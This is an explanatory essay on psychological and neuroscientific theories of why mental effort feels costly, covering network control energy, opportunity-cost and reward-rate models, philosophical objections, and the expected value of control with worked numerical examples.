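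Shi Gu and colleagues calculated average and modal controllability for the human brain in *Controllability of structural brain networks* (2015). Regions with high modal controllability were weakly connected and lay mostly in the frontoparietal and cingulo-opercular networks, which psychologists already associated with cognitive control. Regions with high average controllability tended to be well-connected hubs, especially in the default mode network, which is most active when people rest or let their minds wander. The link between modal controllability and cognitive control is encouraging because the calculation used only the brain's wiring, with no data about effort.

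Damage to the brain's wiring should then make some states require more energy. *Energy Associated With Dynamic Network Changes in Patients With Multiple Sclerosis* compared 325 patients with healthy people. The calculated control energy was higher in patients with impaired thinking than in unimpaired patients or healthy people. The extra energy was needed for moving between states, not for staying in one.

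However, control energy is the sum of the squared inputs to a simplified model of the brain, not a measurement of calories. In this model, doubling an input always doubles its effect. Otto and colleagues treat the model as a way to predict energy use, and it may prove to be a good one. But a patient's higher control energy does not by itself show that their brain burns more fuel or that thinking feels harder to them.

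### The controllosphere and flow

Holroyd (2024) proposes in *The controllosphere* that mental activities feel hard because they take the brain into states that use energy less efficiently. Most of the brain's activity stays within a set of efficient states, which neuroscientists call the intrinsic manifold. The controllosphere is the surrounding region of inefficient states, which the brain enters when it uses a lot of control. Holroyd contrasts this theory with those in which effort is useful because it prompts people to switch to something more rewarding.

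Flow seems to be a counterexample, because people in flow concentrate hard without feeling much effort. Otto and colleagues discuss a possible explanation, that the feeling of effort depends on the difference between the energy the brain uses and the progress it can detect. Suppose a pianist in flow and someone struggling with a 3-back both use 10 units of energy. If the pianist's brain detects progress worth 8 units and the other person's detects progress worth 2, the pianist feels 2 units of effort and the other person feels 8.

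For this to work, the brain must be unable to fully monitor what it does in the controllosphere. People become worse at judging their own accuracy as a task gets harder, which gives the idea some support. But nobody can yet measure the energy or the detected progress well enough to test the subtraction. Until then, a theorist can always explain why a demanding task feels effortless by assuming that the brain detected its progress.

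### Applying the two accounts to the N-back

Otto and colleagues ask whether each account can explain why higher levels of the N-back feel more effortful. They trained simple artificial neural networks to do either the 1-back or the 2-back while ignoring distractions, and compared the networks' internal states before and after each letter.

In the network trained on the 1-back, the states after each letter fell into two groups, one for letters that matched the previous letter and one for letters that did not. In the network trained on the 2-back, the states fell into four groups, because that network also had to remember the previous letter for the next trial. If the groups were equally likely, settling into one would take 1 bit in the 1-back and 2 bits in the 2-back. So the information account predicts that the 2-back will take more effort, and that effort should keep growing with N as people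 have to remember more letters for later trials.

Network control theory makes the same prediction for a different reason. The states before and after each letter were further apart in the 2-back network, so moving between them should take more input. Holding several letters in order may also be harder, because memories tend to drift and need repeated input to stay stable.

The simulation shows that both accounts can explain the basic result, and so can the bottleneck account, in which tasks compete for a shared capacity. Otto and colleagues claim no more than that and describe their versions of the theories as possibly simplistic. The two accounts also overlap mathematically. Suppose that without control the next brain state would vary randomly around some value with variance s², and that an input u shifts that value. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the shifted and unshifted distributions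 is u²/(2s²) nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). This is the control energy multiplied by a constant, so in this case the two theories give the same cost apart from that constant.

The information and network control accounts differ more clearly when people only have to remember something. In the information account, effort comes from changing beliefs, so holding the same letters in memory for a while should take little effort. In the network control account, the pattern of brain activity fades without input, so holding it uses energy at every moment. People's preference for updating their memory over holding it steady favours network control. However, the wages people requested in Master and colleagues' study rose more with updating than with holding, which fits the information account.

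Network control theory allows for both kinds of cost, and Otto and colleagues think it might reconcile the two results. But researchers can't use it to predict which cost should be larger until they calculate the energy for particular tasks. Otto and colleagues suggest recording people's brain activity before and after each letter in the N-back at several levels of N, calculating the cost under each theory, and checking which theory best predicts the same people's effort ratings and choices. A task that separates updating from holding would probably be more informative than the N-back, where both increase together.

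### A ceiling on the energy neurons use

All of this assumes that energy matters to the brain even when there is plenty of it, and some of the clearest evidence for that comes from animals. Otto and colleagues describe recent work in which researchers lifted a limit on mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, in the memory circuits of flies and mice. The animals then stored long-term memories better. So their neurons had been using less energy than they could have, and this had held back their memory even though the animals were not short of food.

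A limit like this could have evolved because energy was often scarce. Starving fruit flies stop forming the kind of long-term memory that takes a lot of energy, and forming such memories can reduce their chances of surviving a shortage of food or water. An animal whose neurons always ran at full power might remember more but starve sooner. Neurons also seem to fire at rates that transmit the most information per unit of energy, which are lower than the rates that would transmit the most information overall.

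The limit on mitochondria is closer to an effort cap than to an empty tank or a learned price. If the neurons had run out of fuel, removing a limit on how fast they use it would not have helped. A learned price could change after good or bad experiences, and a large reward could outweigh it. This limit seems to be built into the cell and shared by flies and mice, so evolution probably set it. Still, the starving flies show that the body's condition can change how much energy goes to memory.

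In *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, Christie and Schrater (2015) propose that the brain has a small reserve of glycogen, a form of glucose stored in the cells that support neurons, and plans how to use it over time. As in the later version of ego depletion, people hold back to protect the reserve unless the reward is large enough. The limit should therefore tighten as the reserve falls, whereas an evolved ceiling should stay the same throughout the day.

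The work on flies and mice is far from explaining why people dislike the 3-back. It measured how well animals stored memories, which happens largely without deliberate thought, and it could not show whether the animals felt anything when they reached the limit. We also don't know whether the same limit applies in the human prefrontal cortex, or whether a reward can raise it.

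## Effort as the cost of not doing something else

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, propose that the cost of mental effort comes from whatever else the person could have been thinking about. Waste, information and control energy, by contrast, are costs of the thinking itself. The paper assumes that the mental processes people use for flexible, deliberate work can serve only a few tasks at once. Someone using them for arithmetic can't use them to plan a holiday, so the arithmetic has an opportunity cost.

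On this model, the brain keeps estimating the cost of not doing something else, and people experience that estimate as effort. Kurzban and colleagues call the feeling "the conscious, experienced measurement of the costs" of continuing a task, and they put most weight on opportunity cost. The unpleasantness of effort would then be useful. In *The effect of opportunity costs on cognitive effort*, Embrey, Mason and colleagues give the example of unrewarding work such as answering emails or grading, where the wish to stop pushes people toward something more worthwhile.

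The model also explains why some mental activity feels effortless. The parts of the brain that handle early vision, for example, can't help with anything else, so using them doesn't take them away from another task.

### Why people slow down without running out

Suppose someone is checking a spreadsheet for mistakes. We can put made-up values on ten more minutes of checking and on the best other use of their attention:

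| Time spent checking | Value of ten more minutes | Value of the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 4 |
| 60 minutes | 5 | 6 |

Checking becomes less valuable once the person has found most of the mistakes. Meanwhile messages are arriving and dinner still needs planning, so after an hour doing something else is worth more. The person then stops, or keeps scrolling while thinking about dinner. Their work gets worse even though they have not used up any mental resource.

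If a manager offers a bonus that raises the value of checking to 9, the person should become careful again at once. A short break would also help, because ten minutes spent answering the messages might bring the value of that alternative back to 3. The model can therefore explain why rest restores performance without assuming that it replenishes a resource.

*Feeling the force*, a study of people working through a simulated workday, distinguishes this kind of fatigue from the kind that follows sleep loss. According to the paper, the model predicts that people on fixed pay will withdraw their effort, because each further stretch of work adds to the cost but not to the reward.

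The later version of ego depletion, in which people hold back to protect a reserve, also predicts that a bonus will restore their effort. The two theories make different predictions when the task and the pay stay the same and only the alternative changes. According to the opportunity-cost model, the spreadsheet should feel harder with a phone on the desk than in an empty room. The reserve theory doesn't predict this unless resisting the phone uses up some of the reserve.

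The article was partly meant to explain why people do worse on a task after a demanding one, but later tests in many laboratories found that this after-effect is close to zero. That isn't a serious problem for the model, because a new task brings its own reward, and the model doesn't require earlier effort to reduce that reward. But the model can therefore fit either a decline or no decline. To test it, researchers have to measure the value of the alternatives separately, before they look at performance.

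### The average reward rate as the cost of time

One way to do this is to use the rewards a person has been earning. If every second could be earning something, a second spent on the present task costs whatever a second usually earns:

cost of time = average reward rate × time occupied

Someone who has been earning 6 points a minute loses about 1 point by thinking for ten seconds, while someone who has been earning 30 points a minute loses 5. To estimate this loss, a person needs only a running estimate of their recent earning rate, not a list of alternatives. A simple way to keep that estimate is to move it part of the way toward each new result. If the estimate is 2 points per second and the person earned 6 per second on the latest trial, moving it a tenth of the way gives 2.4.

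Otto and Daw (2017), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, took this idea from work on how quickly people and animals act. Acting faster is harder work, and acting slowly delays every later reward. If the first cost is C divided by the time taken, and ρ is the average reward rate, then:

total cost = C/τ + ρτ

Here τ is the time taken, and the total is smallest when τ = √(C/ρ). If C is 4, the best time is 2 seconds when the reward rate ρ is 1 point per second, and 1 second when it is 4 points per second. So people should hurry when rewards are plentiful, even if hurrying is tiring.

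Spronkers (2026) notes that this is most intuitive for physical speed. In mental tasks, a careful answer usually takes longer than a hasty one, so a high reward rate should make people answer faster and less carefully. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points. A careful answer takes 2 seconds and is right 95% of the time, and a quick one takes 1 second and is right 75% of the time. If the reward rate is ρ points per second, then after subtracting the points that could have been earned in that time, the careful answer is worth 9.5 − 2ρ and the quick one 7.5 − ρ. The careful answer is better only when ρ is below 2 points per second.

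Money can therefore increase or decrease effort. A larger reward for the present question makes care more worthwhile, but larger rewards for everything else make it less worthwhile. If an employer doubles both, the careful answer in this example is worth 19 − 4ρ and the quick one 15 − 2ρ, where ρ is the old reward rate. The careful answer is still better only when ρ is below 2, so doubling all the rewards doesn't change the choice.

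The evidence mostly fits the theory. Otto and Daw (2019) report that people's effort varied with the opportunity cost of time, and that the strength of this effect depended on how good each person was at cognitive control. In *The Average Reward Rate Modulates Behavioral and Neural Indices of Effortful Control*, Lin, Ristic and colleagues (2022) summarise the behavioral studies as showing that people make more mistakes on tasks requiring control when the average reward rate is high. In their own experiment, the reward rate affected both behavior and measures of brain activity.

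People may also make these mistakes because, having just earned a lot, they care less about a few more points or are excited and therefore careless. The effect is also about how people perform, whereas Kurzban and colleagues' claim was about how effort feels. Otto and colleagues cite other studies in which people's reports of fatigue and boredom partly followed opportunity costs, which is closer to that claim.

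A more direct approach is to give people a real alternative. In *Methylphenidate boosts choices of mental labor over leisure depending on striatal dopamine*, Hofmans, Papadopetraki and colleagues had 50 healthy people choose between a demanding task and leisure time. Methylphenidate, a stimulant prescribed for ADHD, led people to choose work more often, to an extent that depended on how much dopamine their brains could make. This fits the possibility the researchers were testing, that the drug makes people care less about what they give up. But the same group had earlier found that the drug makes people give more weight to a task's benefits, which could also explain the result.

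In the demand selection experiments, people preferred the easy deck even though it didn't end the session any sooner, so time can't be the only thing they were trying to save. If opportunity cost explains this preference, it must include the value of what else the mind could do during the task, as well as the value of finishing sooner.

### Fatigue and boredom as two things worth doing instead

Daw, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *The temporal dynamics of opportunity costs*, ask what the mind might usefully do instead of the task. They focus on two activities that bring no immediate reward but improve later decisions. One is thinking things over, which includes replaying past events and working out better plans, and the other is exploring the world for new information. In their account, fatigue reflects the value of thinking things over, and boredom reflects the value of exploring.

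A delivery driver might learn something about the traffic on every trip but be able to work out better routes only when not driving. If each trip adds 1 point to the value of stopping to think, and a pause costs 5 points in lost earnings, a pause is worth taking after five trips. Once the driver has thought it all through, the value of pausing falls to zero and begins to build again. Fatigue that followed this value would grow with work and disappear with rest, just as it would if work used up a fuel and rest restored it.

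A driver who repeats one familiar route would be bored rather than tired, because they learn nothing on it and so have little to think over, while another road might teach them something. The account can thus explain why a person can be bored without being tired, or tired by work that interests them. It also suggests that a break filled with another demanding task should do little for fatigue, because the person still would not have a chance to think.

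The account explains the driver better than it explains the laboratory results. It is hard to see what someone would gain from thinking over the thousands of random letters they saw during six hours of the 3-back. They may instead have put off thinking about the rest of their life, but then the people who did easy letter tasks in the Paris study should have felt the same pull whenever those tasks kept them from thinking about it. Their fatigue ratings did rise about as much as those of the group doing hard tasks, which fits this explanation, but only the hard-task group began to prefer options with smaller drawbacks.

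### Why the brain would have a bottleneck

Opportunity costs exist only if something is scarce. A person has billions of neurons but can do only about one piece of hard thinking at a time. If control is so useful, why doesn't the brain have several separate control systems?

Otto and colleagues give part of the answer. Fully independent control systems could pull behavior in conflicting directions, much as two sets of commands to one hand would interfere, so something would have to set priorities among them. But one system could set priorities while several beneath it each ran a task, and people usually can't multitask this way.

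The rest of the answer may be that the brain reuses the same internal patterns for many tasks. Suppose a person can respond to an object's colour, shape, size or name in five ways, such as speaking or pressing a key. That makes 20 possible tasks. If each task had a separate pathway, the person would have to learn 20 ways of representing what they see. With shared representations they need only four, and what they learn about recognising colours in order to name them also lets them sort objects by colour. Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen have argued that the brain accepts limits on multitasking in return for this faster learning.

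Sharing causes trouble when two tasks run at once. For example, a person might have to say the ink colour of a printed word aloud while pressing a key to report the word. The two tasks use different features and different responses, but they still conflict because the person has also learned a third task, reading words aloud. Attending to the word for the key press also activates the reading pathway, even though the person isn't trying to read aloud, and this interferes with saying the colour. The person can avoid the conflict by naming the colour before starting the key-press task.

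In simulations published in 2014, Samuel Feng and colleagues found that even a modest amount of sharing quickly produces interference, which limits how many tasks a network can usefully run at once. Simple arithmetic shows why. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, and any pair may conflict. If each pair has the same independent chance of conflicting, the chance that a randomly chosen set of tasks can run together is:

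| Chance that any two tasks conflict | 2 tasks | 5 tasks | 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 82% | 40% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | less than 0.01% |

This calculation exaggerates the problem, because a real brain could pick compatible tasks. But it shows that the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of tasks, and that even a little overlap makes running many tasks together unreliable.

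So the bottleneck may be a sensible way of using shared representations, which is how Otto and colleagues describe it, and the brain may not lack the bandwidth for more control. This would also explain the effect of long practice, which could gradually give a task a pathway of its own. People could then do it alongside something else, and it would stop occupying anything scarce. (Software that can be copied may not face the same limit at all.)

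Separate pathways also have drawbacks. Otto and colleagues describe a trade-off between representations that make fine distinctions and those that treat similar situations alike. Finer representations help with complex tasks and make it quick to switch between well-practised ones, because a small change in brain activity can lead to a different response. But a little noise can also change the response, and there is evidence that finer representations occupy more neurons, which may use more energy. Broader representations work better early in learning. A brain that made the finest possible distinctions might therefore have lower opportunity costs but use more energy.

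The bottleneck explains why people do one demanding task at a time better than it explains why the task is unpleasant. A limit on capacity doesn't by itself make using that capacity unpleasant, so the theory also needs the claim that people feel the value of the other things they could be doing.

### The 2-back and the 3-back again

In the N-back task, letters usually arrive at a fixed pace, so a 3-back takes as long as a 2-back and, at any given average reward rate, uses time of the same value. If both versions also take up all of a person's mental capacity, the person gives up the same alternative for either one, such as a daydream worth 5 points. The opportunity cost should then be 5 points for each, yet people find the 3-back more effortful and will give up money to avoid it.

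Defenders of the model can reply that capacity can be split between activities. *Feeling the force* presents this as part of the original theory, in which daydreaming is always available, gives an immediate reward, and competes more with harder versions of a memory task. Suppose the 1-back leaves 60% of capacity free, the 2-back 40% and the 3-back 20%. If daydreaming with full capacity is worth 5 points, doing the three tasks means giving up 2, 3 and 4 points.

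Otto and colleagues similarly suggest that the 2-back leaves less room for other tasks than the 1-back does because each trial involves more operations. This fits people's preference for updating memory over holding it steady, because holding the same contents for longer would keep the bottleneck closed to other tasks. It also fits their reluctance to switch between rules that use the same stimuli and responses, where the tasks overlap most.

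But the shares of free capacity in the example are invented, and a theorist could choose others to fit almost any result. In Master and colleagues' auction, people asked for the same wage for the 1-back and the 3-detect, and a higher one for the 2-back. The model can account for this if the first two tasks leave equal room for daydreaming and the 2-back leaves less. But if the wages are the only evidence for that, the explanation is circular. Otto and colleagues similarly say that the definition of opportunity cost may be "under-constrained".

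Researchers could tighten the definition by measuring free capacity directly. They could ask people at random moments whether their minds had wandered, or test how well they did a simple second task at each level. A stronger test would change the value of the daydream. If exciting news makes daydreaming worth 10 points, the costs in the example become 4, 6 and 8, and the gap between the 2-back and the 3-back doubles. If hard thinking is simply unpleasant in itself, there is no reason for the news to change the gap.

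### Objections from psychologists

In one of the 30 commentaries printed with the 2013 article, Wouter Kool and Matthew Botvinick, who had worked on the demand selection task, welcomed the move away from the idea that effort uses up a fuel, but thought the focus on opportunity cost was a mistake. They preferred the simpler view that using cognitive control has a cost of its own, whatever else a person could be doing. This view easily accounts for the N-back, because a 3-back requires more control than easier versions. But it doesn't explain where the cost comes from, which the opportunity-cost model set out to do.

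Guido Gendolla and Michael Richter objected that opportunity costs only affect how much effort is justified. In Brehm and Self's rule, an attractive alternative lowers M, the most effort that success is worth. Suppose M falls from 6 to 4 when a friend calls. A person would then abandon a task requiring 5 units of effort, but would still put 2 units into a task requiring 2. This seems right for tasks with a clear standard of success, where opportunity cost can help explain why people give up but not why they work harder on a more difficult task.

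Another commentator pointed out that the number of things a person could be doing at any moment is potentially infinite. The brain can't compare them all, and the article didn't explain how it would compare mathematics with daydreaming. The average reward rate could solve this by summarizing all the alternatives in one number. But that number is the same for a 2-back and a 3-back, so it can't explain why one takes more effort than the other. To explain that, the model has to put a value on daydreaming in particular, so it still needs an account of how the brain compares a task with a specific alternative, though no longer with every possible one.

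In their reply, Kurzban and colleagues still defended cost-benefit models as the best available way to understand the feeling of effort. That approach has held up better than the specific claim about opportunity cost. Many objections, including Kool and Botvinick's, accept that people weigh costs against benefits but disagree about what the cost is.

### Objections from philosophy

Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, reject the broader idea that the feeling of effort signals cost. They argue that theorists who hold this idea use "cost" in two different senses.

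In one example, someone reads a difficult book for a book club. Reading is worth 10 and watching television is worth 5, so reading costs 5 in lost television, and it feels effortful. Half an hour later the book has become gripping, and reading it is worth 15. Television is still worth 5, so the opportunity cost hasn't changed, yet reading no longer feels effortful. The opportunity-cost theory can explain this only if effort depends on the cost relative to the benefit.

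In another example, a cyclist is climbing a steep hill to a party. The climb has a bodily cost of 5 and the party is worth 10. Halfway up, the cyclist learns that Beyoncé is there, which raises the party's worth to 1,000. If effort depended on the cost relative to the benefit, the rest of the climb should feel almost effortless. But the cyclist's legs still hurt, so the absolute cost seems to matter here. A theory of effort as cost therefore needs one meaning for the book and another for the hill, and loses the unity that made it attractive.

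I think the book is the weaker of the two examples. A gripping book may feel easy to read because the story holds the reader's attention, so the reader needs less cognitive control to keep going. Reading it would then use less of what is scarce, so its absolute cost would be lower, and a theorist could use the absolute meaning throughout. The hill is a problem mainly for the relative meaning, and the same problem arises with mental tasks. Someone offered $1,000 to do a 3-back would be much more willing to do it, but we wouldn't expect it to feel effortless.

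Their other objection is that many costs don't feel like effort. A child who watches television instead of doing homework risks falling behind and angering a teacher, but watching television takes no effort. Doing the homework does take effort, and it means missing a good programme. Both choices have costs, so cost alone can't determine which one feels hard. The commentator who asked about the infinite alternatives raised a related worry, that the model doesn't explain why its output is effort and fatigue instead of fear or anxiety.

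Kurzban and colleagues have a partial answer, because their theory is about the cost of occupying a few flexible mental processes, which homework does far more than television. The answer works less well for Holton and Holton's example of a couple having a furious argument. Both know the argument is pointless and that they could be doing something better, and it takes up all their attention, yet carrying on feels easy and stopping takes effort. A defender of the theory would have to say that anger keeps the argument going without much control, or that winning feels very valuable at the time.

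Holton and Holton propose that people feel effort when they resist a signal that pushes them toward some behavior, such as hunger, pain, fatigue or anxiety. Someone who has spent two hours failing to fix a laptop feels effort while resisting the urge to give up. Once they give up, the frustration remains but the effort stops. Their account explains why an easy task can take effort when it is boring, since the person is resisting boredom, and why imagining a long climb takes no effort.

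They discuss a compromise by the philosopher Juan Pablo Bermúdez, in which effort is the feeling of resisting an impulse to stop and the strength of the impulse depends on the estimated cost. They reply that resistance alone explains the feeling of effort and the cost adds nothing to the explanation. But something has to determine how strong the impulse is, and they include the pull of alternative rewards among the signals that are effortful to resist. An opportunity cost could produce that pull.

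Habit is a harder case for Holton and Holton. They hold that resisting a habit doesn't take effort, and give the example of someone who turns toward home after work, forgetting that they had agreed to go to a bar. That may be true of a single wrong turn, but in the Stroop task people have to repeatedly override the habit of reading, and they find this effortful. Holton and Holton could say that the effort comes from resisting boredom or frustration, but then the conflicting items would have to cause more boredom or frustration than the matching ones.

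Their account, like Kurzban's, has to explain why a 3-back would give people a stronger urge to stop than a 2-back. Frustration at making more mistakes is an obvious possible reason, but it can't be the only one, because Westbrook and colleagues found that people discounted the harder levels even after the researchers controlled for accuracy and speed.

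## How the brain might decide how much effort to spend

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed that the brain decides how hard to think about a task by weighing what it expects to gain from cognitive control against the cost of that control. They call the difference the expected value of control.

In Shenhav and colleagues' theory, the brain sends out a control signal that has an identity and an intensity. The identity is what the signal acts on, such as naming the ink colour or reading the word, and the intensity is how strongly it acts. They illustrate this with a simple neural network that does the Stroop task. The connections from a printed word to saying that word are stronger than those from an ink colour to saying its name. The control signal boosts the colour pathway. If the boost is weak, both answers become active at once, and the network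 answers slowly or gives the wrong one. With a stronger boost, the network names the colour.

The same task can call for different signals depending on the incentives. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* found that people tend to answer faster when they earn rewards for doing well, and more slowly and accurately when they lose something for doing badly. One cost-benefit calculation can produce both patterns, because a penalty adds to the loss from each mistake.

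### The equation

The expected value of control is:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The state is the person's situation, including how difficult the task is and how motivated they are. The outcomes are what could happen next, such as a correct answer or a mistake, and Pr is the probability of each one if the person applies that signal in that state. The sum covers all possible outcomes. The cost depends only on the signal and rises with its intensity.

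The value of an outcome includes what it leads to:

Value(outcome) = immediate reward + γ × (the best EVC available afterwards)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Suppose solving a practice problem is worth 1 point now and lets a student earn 10 points on an exam later. With γ at 0.9, solving the problem is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 points, and with γ at 0.2 it is worth 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. An impatient student, whose γ is low, would therefore put less effort into practice, even if they find thinking no harder than other students do.

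The brain then compares the available signals and uses the one with the highest expected value. Suppose a task has two possible answers, so that guessing is right half the time, and effort u raises accuracy to:

accuracy = 1 − ½e^(−u)

If a correct answer earns R points and each unit of effort subtracts 1 point, the expected value of spending u units of effort is R × accuracy − u. This is highest when u = ln(R/2), or when u = 0 if R is 2 or less.

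| Reward for a correct answer | Share that depends on performance | Best effort | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | Half | 0.9 | 80% |
| 10 | All | 1.6 | 90% |
| 100 | All | 3.9 | 99% |

With a reward of 10, a person who guesses expects 5 points. Putting in 1.6 units of effort raises that to 9 points, or 7.4 after subtracting the effort. Raising effort to 3 would increase accuracy to about 97.5%, but leave less than 6.8 points after the subtraction. With a reward of 2, even the first bit of effort adds only as many points as it takes away. If chance decides half of the reward of 10, only 5 points depend on performance, so the person tries about as hard as they would for a reward of 5.

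The cost in this theory is an effort price. In the example, multiplying the reward by ten always adds about 2.3 units of effort.

The theory can also explain why people stop trying when a task becomes too hard. Let a be how much each unit of effort helps, so that accuracy is 1 − ½e^(−au), and keep the reward at 10. As the task gets harder, a falls:

| How much each unit of effort helps (a) | Best effort | Accuracy |
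|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50% |

As a task gets harder, effort first rises to make up for the difficulty, then falls because it achieves too little. Under Brehm and Self's rule, people also give up on tasks that demand too much, but their effort drops suddenly. Here it drops gradually because a slightly better chance of being right is still worth something. Either version fits the finding that children's pupils widened and then narrowed as a string of digits grew too long.

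### Separating the reward from the power to earn it

In most experiments on reward, trying harder always makes the reward more likely. The theory also predicts that people will try less hard when their effort makes less difference, even if they expect to earn the same amount. A team at Brown University that had helped develop the theory tested this in three experiments published in 2021.

Before each Stroop item, participants saw a picture showing whether they could win $0.10 or $1.00, and whether winning would depend on a fast and correct answer or on chance. The computer paid out on chance trials about as often as it recently had on performance trials. This kept expected earnings the same, so the two kinds of trial differed only in whether trying hard would help.

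In the first experiment, with 21 people, correct answers came about 10 milliseconds faster when the reward was high and 15 milliseconds faster when it depended on performance. In the second, with 44 people, both differences were 5 to 6 milliseconds. The faster answers were no less accurate. A third experiment, with 35 people, used four levels of reward and four levels of dependence on performance, from 25% to 100%. People were fastest when both were at their highest. In the last two experiments, a larger reward had a larger effect when it depended more on performance, as expected if the brain multiplies the two together. The first experiment showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically reliable.

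In the second experiment, the researchers also measured two brain waves with EEG. The P3b peaks about a quarter to half a second after the picture appears, and the slower contingent negative variation builds up as people get ready for the Stroop item. Both were larger when the reward was high and when it depended on performance, but these two factors combined only in the later wave (p = .046). People also answered faster and more accurately on trials with larger waves. The researchers concluded that the brain first assesses the reward and the usefulness of effort separately, then combines them to decide how hard to try. The evidence for that order rests partly on a p value just below the usual threshold, so the result needs repeating.

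The researchers had expected pupils to widen when the reward was high or depended on performance, but the size of the reward made no difference, and pupils were smaller when performance mattered. The researchers suggest that pupil size reflected arousal, which might increase when people are uncertain about a payment that depends on chance. If so, this is another case in which pupil size doesn't match effort. People also kept trying quite hard when their performance didn't affect the reward. They may have liked being right for its own sake, found it a nuisance to keep adjusting their effort from one item to the next, or learned from everyday life that effort usually brings rewards.

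These experiments are good evidence that people weigh the benefits of effort, but weaker evidence that they weigh its drawbacks, because the researchers did not vary them. People might also answer slightly faster for a dollar if effort had no drawbacks and they gave more attention to things that mattered.

### The cingulate cortex

Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers link to both detecting conflict and weighing effort, calculates the expected value of control and uses it to choose a control signal. In their account, other regions supply information about rewards, and the lateral prefrontal cortex carries out the decision by holding the task in mind and strengthening the pathways the task requires.

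Several findings fit this division of labour:

- Kouneiher and colleagues (2009) asked people to judge letters and found more cingulate activity when the judgment was harder. Activity also rose when the average reward in a block of trials was higher, whether or not there was a bonus on the particular trial. The theory predicts both, since difficulty and reward can each justify more control.
- McGuire and Botvinick (2010) found that the more a demanding task engaged a person's cingulate, the more that person later avoided the task.
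- Sheth and colleagues (2012) studied patients about to have a cingulotomy, an operation that destroys part of the cingulate. Before surgery, the patients handled a conflicting item faster if the previous one had also conflicted, as most people do. After surgery, this adjustment disappeared.
- *Understanding cingulotomy’s therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models* describes a patient with damage to the anterior cingulate who could not report which Stroop trials were harder, although healthy people could.

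Evidence from surgery is stronger than evidence from brain scans because it suggests that the region contributes to the adjustment, rather than just being active at the same time. But an operation may also damage nearby connections, and losing one kind of adjustment doesn't show that the region calculates an expected value.

More recently, Yee, Crawford and colleagues reported in *Dorsal anterior cingulate cortex encodes the integrated incentive motivational value* that the region responds to the combined motivational value of doing a task well. This is close to the payoff from effort before its cost is subtracted.

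Two findings about the cingulate seem to conflict, but the theory can explain both. Brain scans show less cingulate activity on the second of two conflicting items in a row, when control is already higher, which suggests that the region monitors conflict. Sheth and colleagues' recordings from single neurons showed more activity on the second item, which suggests that the region sets the level of control. Shenhav and colleagues say that in their theory the region does both, and they describe the difference between the two methods as a challenge for further research. Until someone can predict which role each method will detect, results like these can't count against the theory.

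Foraging is the most disputed case. Kolling and colleagues (2012) gave people a pair of gambles and let them pay to swap it for another pair that might be better. Cingulate activity rose as the alternatives became more attractive than the current pair. Shenhav and colleagues interpret this as the value of control, because giving up what one has to search for something better means overriding a default. Kolling, Behrens and colleagues (2016) instead argue in *Multiple signals in anterior cingulate cortex* that the region carries several signals, including the value of changing behavior and the updating of beliefs about the world, and that both remain after accounting for difficulty. Shenhav et al. (2016) replied that the region has a single function, choosing how much control is worth the effort, which they think can explain its involvement in evaluation and motivation as well as in control.

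*Anterior cingulate is a source of valence-specific information about value and uncertainty* lists four other views of what the region does: that it ranks outcomes by value, that it handles threat and pain, that it directs attention to performance and errors, and that it processes uncertainty. Some researchers also think the region itself keeps a task going, a job that Shenhav and colleagues assign to the lateral prefrontal cortex.

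These views are hard to compare because researchers have to turn each one into a precise prediction about brain activity, and the prediction may be wrong even if the view is right. In one recent experiment, models of learning seemed to explain cingulate activity better than a model of control. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* disputes this because the evidence for that particular control model was already doubtful, so its failure is only weak evidence against the control view in general.

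People could weigh the payoff of effort against its cost, as the equation describes, even if the cingulate does something else and several regions share the calculation.

### Learning when effort pays

The calculation could itself take effort. To work out the best signal for a Stroop item, the brain would have to predict the results of many possible signals, and the habit of reading would produce an answer before the brain finished. Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, suggest that people instead learn from experience how much control tends to be worth in situations with particular features. They call this the learned value of control.

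With one feature f and one signal of intensity c, their formula is:

learned value = w₀ + w₁f + w₂c + w₃fc − cost(c) − w₄T

T is the time taken to respond, and the w's are weights that the person adjusts after each experience. The full model adds up many features and signals. The most important weight is w₃, because it changes how valuable control is when the feature is present.

Suppose f is 1 when a word appears in red ink and 0 otherwise. A person has learned that control is worth 1 point per unit in general (w₂ = 1) and 3 points more when the ink is red (w₃ = 3). If control of intensity c subtracts 2c² points and we ignore response time, the best intensity is 0.25 for other colours and 1 for red. The person can increase control as soon as they see red, without working anything out. They act on a random draw from the weights they consider plausible, so when they are uncertain they sometimes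 try a level other than the one that currently looks best and learn from the result.

Lieder and colleagues compared the model with the results of five earlier experiments. In one, people searched for a letter T among letters in coloured circles, and during training the T always appeared in the green circle. People got faster during training and slowed down when the T began to appear elsewhere. The model reproduced this pattern without being fitted to the data, and did so better than two simpler models. In another experiment, people learned that pictures of some animals usually carried the wrong animal's name. They then did better with new pictures of the same animals, so they had learned something about the category, not only the pictures they had seen. The model did the same because its weights are attached to features rather than to individual pictures.

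The learned value model's simulations did not always match people's behaviour closely. In one experiment, people named the colour of a square and ignored the squares beside it. They answered matching items 27 milliseconds faster after a rewarded matching item than after a rewarded conflicting one, but the model predicted a difference of 7 milliseconds. The simpler models might also have competed better if they had not been limited to turning control on or off in the Stroop-like tasks, where the learned value model could set it at any level.

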